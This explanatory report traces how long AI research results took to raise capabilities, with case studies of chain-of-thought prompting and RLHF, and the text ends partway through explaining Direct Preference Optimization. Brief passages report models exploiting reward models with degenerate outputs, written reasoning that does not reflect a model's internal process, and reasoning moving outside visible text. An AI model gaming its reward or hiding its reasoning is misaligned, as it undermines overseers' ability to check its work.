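# The delay before AI research results show their effect on capabilities

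## What does it mean for a research result to show its capability effect late?

Some AI research results make AI systems more capable only months or years after they become public. For example, OpenAI described the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. About twenty months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large language models solve far more arithmetic problems when the prompt leads them to write out their working. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then ran the comparison on the original GPT-3. The model got 8.1% of a set of multi-step word problems right when the prompt contained eight solved examples with only the answers, and 44.3% when the same examples also included the working.

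Both scores come from the same model, so the prompt accounts for the whole difference. A tester who judged GPT-3 in 2020 by the usual method, a few solved examples followed by a question, would have greatly underestimated its arithmetic. People who judge research have the same difficulty predicting, soon after a paper comes out, whether it will make AI systems more powerful. This is a particular problem for safety research, which is meant to reduce danger but sometimes speeds up the development of the systems its researchers worry about.

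### Language models, training and elicitation

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers build one in stages. In the pretraining stage, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), the network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the connections between units so that the actual next word gets a higher probability in similar contexts. This stage accounts for much of a model's cost. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and Bowman cites an estimate that training it took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as training the first GPT model.

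A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it tends to continue a user's instruction instead of following it. Post-training is the further training that makes such a model usable. Developers may train it to match good human demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning), or strengthen and weaken its behaviours according to people's judgements of its outputs (a form of reinforcement learning). Prompting, by contrast, leaves the model itself unchanged. Post-training matters more for capability now than it did at the time of GPT-3. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, while recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

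Elicitation means getting a trained model to show abilities it already has, by prompting, tools or light training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between post-training that makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely, which is elicitation, and post-training that widens what the model can reach, which is creation. The training method alone does not determine which of these happened. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may pass on something new, while reinforcement learning that holds the model close to its starting point may only amplify what was there. An overhang is ability that existing models or hardware would allow but that nobody has yet drawn out, such as GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic before somebody wrote the right prompt.

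*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of addition to finished models: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work), ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data. These help on different tasks, so the review converts each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a prompting method raises a score as much as five times the training computation would have, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. Most of the additions came out above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. The review includes no new experiments, and its figures describe models from 2023 and before, so the exact factors deserve little weight now. The gap in cost is the more useful finding, because it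 means that people who could never afford to train a leading model can still get more out of one at any time after its release.

### Safety research, capabilities research and what they share

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things with fewer resources. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse and hidden functions), alignment (making the systems themselves less hazardous, for example by reducing dishonesty), and systemic safety (reducing risks in the organisations and society around the systems).

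These definitions sort research by purpose, which is a poor guide to its effect. Pretraining made models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also improved several robustness and monitoring measures. Research with a safety goal can also improve capabilities. Some researchers count learning what users prefer as a safety goal, but users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can make a model more capable in general. Work on truthfulness can have the same effect, because one way to make a model more truthful is to make it right more often. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* adds that better reasoning makes a model better at avoiding harmful answers but may also make it better at deceiving people.

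A checklist in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes helpfulness, informativeness and "executing clear instructions" as general capability goals, alongside reasoning, planning and efficiency. Much of what people call alignment work would advance at least one of these goals.

A capability effect is any change in what AI systems can do, or in how cheaply they do it, that follows from a research result. If the research's stated purpose was safety, the effect is a capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced a closely related term using the example of a researcher who improves a model's score on a safety measure. If the method also raises the model's general ability, that rise is the externality. They do not think it is inevitable. In their data on anomaly detection (flagging inputs unlike anything in training), more accurate models tend to be better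 detectors, but some methods improve detection without changing accuracy much.

They compare models at one moment, and accordingly recommend reporting the safety metric alongside proxies for general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. But a capability externality can also appear years later, in someone else's model, on a task that nobody thought to measure at the time.

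Step-by-step prompting had a capability effect, but this was not a capability externality because the work did not begin as safety research. Wei and colleagues wanted to improve reasoning, and they describe interpretability, the chance to see how a model reached its answer, as "just a side effect". The example belongs here because its delay is unusually easy to see.

Counterfactual acceleration, unlike a lag, is how much sooner a capability arrived than it would have without the result. Suppose a group publishes a method in January, a leading developer's model gains from it in December, and a rival group was on course to publish the same method in March. The lag from publication to the developer's model is eleven months, but the acceleration is probably about two months. Acceleration matters most to anyone worried about speeding up AI, but estimating it requires guessing when the capability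 would have arrived without the result, whereas a lag can be calculated from the dates of actual events.

### Five dates for one result

Any research result can have up to five dates:

- discovery, when someone first finds it, in public or not;
- publication, when it first appears in public;
- demonstration, when someone first shows publicly, with measurements, that it raises capability;
- adoption, when a leading developer is first on record as using it, or a direct descendant of it, in a released model;
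- credit, when other people attribute a gain in capability to it.

The effect lag is the time from a result's first public appearance to a later dated event that shows its capability effect. That event can be a demonstration of the effect, adoption of the result, or credit given to it, and these can be years apart. Suppose a safety group publishes a way to train a model to mark the weak steps in its own answers, so that human reviewers can catch mistakes. Six months after the paper, another team shows that having the model redo the marked steps raises its test scores. A leading developer later lists the method in the technical report for a new model, and much later a survey article credits it as the source of a family of improvements.

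| Event | Date (invented) | Months since discovery | Months since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | November 2018 | 0 | – |
| Publication | March 2019 | 4 | 0 |
| Demonstration | September 2019 | 10 | 6 |
| Adoption | September 2020 | 22 | 18 |
| Credit | May 2023 | 54 | 50 |

So the lag is 6, 18 or 50 months, and all three numbers are correct. A writer could accurately quote the 6 to argue that safety research feeds quickly into capabilities, or the 50 to argue that it feeds in slowly.

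In real cases, the dates in the table can coincide or come in a different order. Wei and colleagues published their method and demonstrated it in the same paper. Earlier, in 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" and showed it working on a simple arithmetic problem, but did not test it across a range of tasks. Kojima and colleagues tested it in 2022 on a later version of GPT-3. It raised accuracy on the word problems from 17.7% to 72.2%, compared with 78.7% for their own prompt, "Let's think step by step". On a strict reading, Reynolds and McDonell's result was published in 2021 but not demonstrated until others tested it in 2022. That they came so close to demonstrating it themselves also suggests that the counterfactual acceleration from any single paper on this method was small, though nobody can prove that.

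The end dates also differ in reliability. A demonstration date is usually the most reliable, since it comes with a paper and numbers. An adoption date depends on what developers disclose, and Bowman wrote in 2023 that they no longer generally disclosed the techniques behind their newest models. A documented adoption date is therefore best read as the latest possible one. The date of credit is the least reliable. Bowman cites four papers together when discussing how people discovered GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, so a historian who wanted one date would have to choose among them.

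The choice of start date causes just as much trouble. GPT-3's lag to Wei and colleagues' paper of January 2022 is about twenty months when counted from the paper that described the model. It is about nineteen months from 11 June 2020, when OpenAI (2020) opened access in a private beta, and only about two from 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries. These start dates all concern the model, and counting from the idea of the prompt gives yet another lag. From here on, this report always gives both end points, because readers can't check a figure like "twenty months" without them.

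### What "late" can mean

Even with both dates fixed, a long lag can describe quite different situations.

The effect may not have existed yet. Kojima and colleagues also tried their phrase on GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, and accuracy on the same word problems fell from 3.2% to 2.2%. Wei and colleagues found gains only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, and many smaller models did worse with worked examples than without. This threshold is approximate, since the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM improved from 9.6% to 29.9% on a benchmark of mathematical word problems. A researcher who tested step-by-step prompting in 2019 would probably have reported, correctly, that it did not help.

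In other cases the effect existed but nobody had measured it. This is the simplest explanation of GPT-3's jump from 8.1% to 44.3%. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a note last updated in January 2024, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 and chain-of-thought papers and infers that it may not be possible to test a model's capabilities reliably before public release. That worry is fair, but this test needed only eight worked examples, so the case is stronger evidence that testers can miss an ability than that they inevitably will.

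Researchers can rerun a later method on an older model, if it is still available, to find out whether an effect already existed but nobody had looked for it, or did not yet exist. The GPT-3 result in Wei and colleagues' paper, a rise from 15.6% to 46.9% on mathematical word problems, cannot show what the 2020 model could do, because it comes from text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained further. Kojima and colleagues tested both versions on their own set of problems, using the same eight worked examples. The original scored 44.3% and the later version scored 93.0%. So part of the ability that people admired in 2022 already existed in the 2020 model, and part of it probably came from the later training.

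Finally, some people may have known about the effect and not published it. Bowman points to a collection of unpublished reports of GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, so "nobody had looked" is too strong even for the opening example. Companies can also withhold findings deliberately, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Private knowledge can make the measured lag too short or too long. If a laboratory held a result for a year before publishing it, the true delay from discovery to effect is a year longer than the public record shows. If it published promptly but kept the resulting gains to itself, the effect came earlier than outsiders could have known.

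## How long did step-by-step prompting take to show what it could do?

In July 2020, players of a text-adventure game posted about getting GPT-3 to work through arithmetic one step at a time. Wei and colleagues measured the effect about 18 months later, in January 2022. OpenAI released a model trained to reason in writing in September 2024, about 50 months after the posts. Whether to count from the posts depends on how much credit the players deserve for the technique.

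### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every word it produces. If it answers a five-step problem straight away, it must fit all five steps into the computation for one word. Writing the steps out first lets it read each intermediate result back before producing the next, so its text serves as working memory.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern offers a simple model of the benefit in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021). Suppose a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability P, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then Pⁿ. With five steps, the model succeeds 59% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 95% of the time if each is 99% reliable. With ten steps, the figures are 35% and 90%. A modest gain in the reliability of each step therefore produces a large gain overall. Writing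 the steps down can make each one more reliable, because each written step is an easier problem than the whole. Gwern guesses that a model answering directly might have to be more than ten times larger to improve as much.

The same arithmetic may explain why small models gain little from step-by-step prompting. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will get five steps in a row right only about 3% of the time, and a longer solution gives it more chances to make a mistake. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never catches one, so a model that checks its work can do better than the formula predicts.

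Models don't write out their working unprompted, even though it helps so much. Gwern speculates that this is because people seldom show their working in the text that models learn to imitate, so a model tends to answer at once, as most writers do.

### What the users of 2020 found

AI Dungeon is a game in which a language model continues a story in response to what the player types. In 2020 its paid version, Dragon, ran on GPT-3, which made it one of the few ways to use the model while OpenAI's service was in private beta. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic. OpenAI's paper reported that it answered 29.2% of two-digit multiplications correctly when the prompt included example problems with answers but no steps.

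Some players found that it did better if they had a character in the story talk through the problem. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several of the original threads from the message board 4chan. In one, players talk to Holo, a wolf goddess from a Japanese fantasy series, and in another they get a character from a visual novel to do arithmetic. The earliest entries with an exact date are two Twitter posts of 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid. On the same day, Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", since a bad answer may only mean that the prompt was bad.

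The longest surviving account is probably Zach Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a forum post about adding up a list of numbers. Robertson first asked the model to propose a procedure, but had to correct the muddled one it gave. He then split the job between two copies of GPT-3, one that took the first number off the list and one that kept a running total. Together they correctly added 9, 3, 4 and 5 to get 21. The model had trouble with larger sums. After some coaching on carrying digits, it added 245 and 76 correctly, but then gave 1241 as the sum of 115 and 23. Robertson called the idea unoriginal, though he knew of no earlier implementation.

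These posts contain the essential method, but most don't measure how well it worked. Robertson gave no success rate over a fixed set of problems and didn't compare his results with asking the same questions directly. His full run included two "re-rolls", in which the user discards a reply and asks for another. Re-rolling is harmless in a game, but a success rate that leaves out the discarded replies is meaningless. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a collection of tips for users, even suggests rerolling until the right answer appears. One commenter on Robertson's post worried that the most impressive examples would be those where the human had quietly done much of the work in the prompt.

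AI Dungeon was also a poor place to test prompts. Its creator Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned on 2 August that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. AI Dungeon's developer had also trained its version of the model further on its own data. If a player got a silly first answer and a sensible second one, the two answers might have come from different models.

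At least one user did report a score. Gwern's directory lists a 2020 write-up by Brockman whose title reports 69% on the development questions of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3's few-shot score on this test was about chance. If Brockman's result counts as a demonstration, there was almost no delay. It is a weak one, though, because people use development questions to improve a method, so the high score may partly reflect tuning the prompt to those questions. The task also tested word meanings, while the later gains were largest in multi-step arithmetic.

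Nobody seems to have recorded why most researchers left the idea alone, so any explanation is partly a guess. The posts were hard to reproduce. Two commenters tried prompts like Robertson's in AI Dungeon and got much worse results, and one of them suspected that the game ran a weaker model. Most researchers could not use GPT-3 directly, and the smaller models they could use would have shown no benefit. Excitement about the game may also have made the results less credible. A July 2020 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *GPT-3, etc*, treated AI Dungeon conversations as early versions of passing the Turing test and solving general problems, and a careful reader could reasonably have dismissed the arithmetic as part of the same enthusiasm. Reynolds and McDonell did take up the idea, and published their step-by-step prompt early in 2021.

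Alex Reisner told the players' story in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, under the title *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. Lara Translate's summary of the article, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, makes the more modest claim that they were among the first people to see the technique in action, which is easier to defend. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues had already trained networks to write out a rationale before answering algebra problems, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). The players deserve credit for discovering and publishing that a large general-purpose model would do this on request, without special training, but they did not establish how much this helped.

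The influence of the 2020 posts is harder to establish. Gwern writes that several academic groups later "rediscovered" the method. If those groups found it independently, the posts brought the capability forward by little or nothing.

### The first measurements

The first clear comparison came from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, October 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. A model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) scored 20.6% when trained on solutions with the working written out, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer. The researchers reported this in passing, because the paper was mainly about training a second model to pick the best of many attempted solutions.

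A month later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues made written steps the main subject of *Show Your Work* (2021). They gave models a "scratchpad", a space for intermediate results before the answer, and tested them on long addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting what short programs would do. On polynomials, a model that saw only a few examples scored 8.8% without the scratchpad and 20.1% with it. After training on the task, the scores were 31.8% without it and 50.7% with it.

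Wei and colleagues then showed how far prompting alone could go. They tried solved examples with and without the working, which they called a chain of thought, on models from several families, at several sizes, on arithmetic, common-sense and symbol-manipulation tasks. Their GSM8K scores for two families of Google models were as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With written steps |
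|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Both families show the dependence on size described earlier, though researchers still dispute whether abilities like this really appear suddenly as models grow.

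The PaLM result had an obvious consequence. Cobbe and colleagues had reached about 55% on GSM8K by training GPT-3 on thousands of solutions and adding the second model to choose among its attempts. PaLM did slightly better with eight examples in a prompt. (Google announced PaLM only in April 2022, so these figures are a little younger than the January paper. Kojima and colleagues' summary also gives 17.9% for standard prompting, and published scores with written steps range from about 57% to 58%.)

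Wei and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations on the largest LaMDA model. To test whether the extra words helped by giving the model more time to compute, they had it write a row of dots before the answer. It scored 6.4%, about the same as with no working. To test whether the reasoning in the examples helped by reminding the model of relevant facts, they moved the reasoning to after the answer, and the model scored 6.1%. The steps helped only when they had real content and came before the answer, as expected if the model uses them as working memory.

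In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question and let the model write, then fed that text back in a second prompt to get the final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of the later version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%.

Wang, Wei and colleagues got still more out of the same models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (March 2022). They had PaLM solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, which raised its GSM8K score to 74.4%. Chains of reasoning tend to go wrong in different ways, so the wrong answers are spread out and the correct answer is more likely to be the most common.

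### From a prompt to a way of training

The larger effects came once developers used written reasoning as training material.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) described a training loop. The model attempts a set of problems with written steps, and the researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. When the model gets a problem wrong, they give it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They train the original model on everything they kept, then repeat the process with the improved model. With this method, GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% on a common-sense test, compared with 60.0% when trained on answers alone. That nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about thirty times its size. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% when trained on answers alone, so it still failed most of the problems.

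GPT-J is far smaller than the models that gained from Wei and colleagues' prompt. Training could therefore produce an effect at a size where prompting produced none, and someone who tested small models only with prompts would have been too pessimistic. A weakness of the training loop is that it keeps any solution with the right final answer, even if the reasoning is bad.

That weakness motivated process supervision, which judges each step of a solution instead of only its result. DeepMind researchers compared the two approaches in *Solving Math Word Problems With Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). Both gave similar rates of wrong final answers, but judging the steps led to far fewer correct answers with faulty reasoning. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) tested process supervision on harder problems.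 Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers trained a model to predict those marks. They then used the model to choose the best of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 competition problems. Its choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is also good for alignment, because it rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse. Safety methods often make a model perform worse, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. They wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improved performance. This gain in capability was part of the case for the method from the start, so there was no delay in demonstrating it. Whether to call the gain a capability externality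 is a matter of taste, since the paper offered better mathematics and better alignment together.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that the model improved both with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying test for the national olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing flagship, solved 12%. OpenAI released only a weaker preview of o1 to the public that day.

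The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights free to download and an unusually full account of the method. This was just over four months after the release of o1, though *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026), an essay tracing the same lineage, gives the gap as five. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned without any human examples of reasoning. The researchers gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct results and tidy formatting. Its score on the same examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

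The paper also reports that DeepSeek tried process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps, and concluded that the benefit did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training. Process supervision is the only development in this history with an explicit safety argument behind it, but it has no documented role in either of the models that made reasoning famous. It may have helped with o1, since OpenAI did not disclose how it assigned rewards for that model.

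Some of the gain from all this training may still be elicitation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given hundreds of attempts. If that holds generally, the training mostly made models more likely to produce good solutions that they could already reach occasionally. The comparison covers published training recipes from early 2025, so the result may not hold for the much heavier training that leading developers have done since.

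### The lag to each end point

The table counts from two starting points, the dated posts of 17 July 2020 and Wei and colleagues' paper of 28 January 2022, and rounds to the nearest month. It includes an event that histories of reasoning models tend to skip, Google's October 2022 release of Flan-T5, a family of fairly small models. The accompanying paper, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022), describes training on chain-of-thought data.

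| Event | Date | Months since the July 2020 posts | Months since Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues compare training with and without steps | 27 October 2021 | 15 | – |
| Nye and colleagues test scratchpads | 30 November 2021 | 16 | – |
| Wei and colleagues test prompts with written steps | 28 January 2022 | 18 | 0 |
| STaR trains a model on its own correct reasoning | 28 March 2022 | 20 | 2 |
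| Kojima and colleagues test "Let's think step by step" | 24 May 2022 | 22 | 4 |
| Google releases Flan-T5 | 20 October 2022 | 27 | 9 |
| Lightman and colleagues test process supervision | 31 May 2023 | 34 | 16 |
| OpenAI releases a preview of o1 | 12 September 2024 | 50 | 31 |
| DeepSeek releases R1 | 20 January 2025 | 54 | 36 |

The best single figure for the time to demonstration is 18 months. Cobbe and colleagues' result came three months before the demonstration, but it concerned trained models, while the players' finding was about prompting.

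Adoption is harder to date. Flan-T5 already counts as adoption, almost two years before o1, and *NN Inner Monologue* describes training on step-by-step examples as standard by 2023 and responsible for large gains. Released models had used the technique for some time when o1 appeared in September 2024, but o1 produced a result too large to overlook. Most accounts date adoption from o1, which gives a delay of 50 months from the posts or 31 from Wei and colleagues' paper.

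In the first 18 of the 50 months, GPT-3 could already produce a large part of the effect, and showing it required only a proper test. During the next 31, developers had to work out how to train models on written reasoning at scale. An o1-style prompt could not have got o1's scores out of a 2022 model. To foresee those scores, a reviewer in 2020 would have had to predict years of other people's engineering.

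### Reasoning models in 2026

Written reasoning is now ordinary and has spread to models that developers do not market as reasoning models. Maini (2025) traced this trend in OpenAI's releases from June 2023 to August 2025. Frontier models still depend heavily on written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Woodruff et al., 2026) examined what they can do without it. According to Gwern's directory, they solved problems about three minutes long half the time.

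Researchers are less sure what the written steps represent. A scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) agrees that they improve accuracy but says that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that one can delete much of it without harm. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise models by reading their reasoning.

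Models may also be starting to do some of their reasoning out of sight again. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model reason outside the text it writes. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues had published a method of that name in February 2025, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model runs the same block of its network repeatedly before it produces a word, so it can think for longer without writing more. If the reports are right and Astra's technique descends from that work, its reported adoption came about 19 months after publication, compared with 31 months from Wei and colleagues' paper to o1.

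## How did training on human preferences go from safety research to product?

Unlike step-by-step prompting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published work using it to train AI to play video games and control simulated robots. In January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained on human preferences the default for its customers, and it released ChatGPT that November. These dates are fairly clear, but people who know the history well still disagree about how much sooner capable AI arrived because of this work.

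### How the method works

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write down a rule for producing one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts, starting with a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries.

The first step is to collect comparisons, in which people see two summaries of the same post and choose the better one. Comparisons are easier to give consistently than scores out of ten, which tend to drift as a labeller gets used to the model's output.

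The researchers then train a reward model, a copy of the language model altered to produce a single number instead of text. Call this number r(x, y) for a summary y of a post x. Only differences between scores matter. The probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B is taken to be

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

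loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores the preferred summary 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected summary 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

In the last step, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. This step needs no people, so a modest number of human judgements can guide millions of practice attempts. But the reward model is reliable only for text like the text that people judged, and a language model under enough pressure will find strange outputs that score well. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

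R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a model trained without the penalty and rewarded for cheerful text wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

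### From simulated robots to summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained AI agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, and did not involve language. People compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent attempting a task. The agent never saw the task's real score. With 700 comparisons per task, it nearly matched agents trained on the real score in eight robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent beat conventional training at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring rule, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

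"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gave two reasons for training on human preferences. The first was that many useful tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and overcoming this problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" (reinforcement learning with large neural networks). The second was that the same problem was behind concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values. A reader in 2017 could therefore have expected some effect on capabilities, though probably not that it would come through a chatbot.

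Christiano and colleagues say that their approach follows work by other researchers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was making it work with modern neural networks and much harder tasks. June 2017 is therefore a reasonable starting date for RLHF as developers now use it, but the idea of learning from human preferences is older.

Paul Christiano, who later led the OpenAI team, had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, as he recalls in his January 2023 forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. An early prototype in mid-2017 used an older kind of network and did not look promising enough to scale up, and the project took much longer than planned.

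Ziegler and colleagues published a version of this training for language models in September 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For two of their tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. About 5,000 human judgements were enough to train the model for each style, and people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

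Summaries went less well, even with 60,000 judgements. The model mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. However, they slightly preferred a simple program that took the first three sentences to the model. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some of them probably used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

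A bug in this project also showed that the method can train a model to produce text that people rate poorly. The bug reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep, and by the end of the training run the model answered every prompt, however innocent, with fluent, sexually explicit text.

Ziegler and colleagues called this use of human feedback "important both from a capability and safety perspective". They expected it to improve capabilities in dialogue, where success is hard to define without a person. They also saw it as a step towards safety methods in which people and AI systems discuss a question in words, so that people can supervise systems whose work they can't easily check.

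Stiennon and colleagues fixed many of the problems a year later. They sent work to labellers in large batches, trained them closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Some of this advantage came from writing longer summaries. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

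"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" described its work as motivated "in part" by longer-term concerns about AI systems that do not do what people want. It said that a summariser's mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm, but that a more powerful system's mistakes might be harder to spot and more harmful.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from a single task to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers made. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the answers for the initial imitation stage and the rankings to train the reward model.

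The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

The small InstructGPT model did not necessarily know as much as the large GPT-3 model. GPT-3 had no post-training, so people who simply typed what they wanted got little of its ability, and InstructGPT made more of that ability usable. On several standard tests of skills such as reading comprehension and translation, the first RLHF models scored lower than GPT-3, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the training. A reviewer who looked only at those tests in early 2022 might have concluded that the method that led to ChatGPT slightly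 reduced capability.

The stated purpose of training on human preferences was alignment, meaning getting a model to act on its user's intentions. Following instructions well also makes a model worth paying for. The safety goal and the commercial goal were nearly the same, so it is hard to call the commercial benefit a side effect.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT but collected the data differently. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI did not disclose how much feedback it had collected. It presented ChatGPT as a research preview to gather users' reactions and reveal the model's strengths and weaknesses, and at launch it published no benchmark results comparable to those in the earlier papers. The most important measure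 was public use, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### Preference training since ChatGPT

By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, according to the survey *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. In May of that year, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization*, a simpler alternative that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

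The method relies on a known result about the penalised reward above. For any reward model, the best possible language model has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

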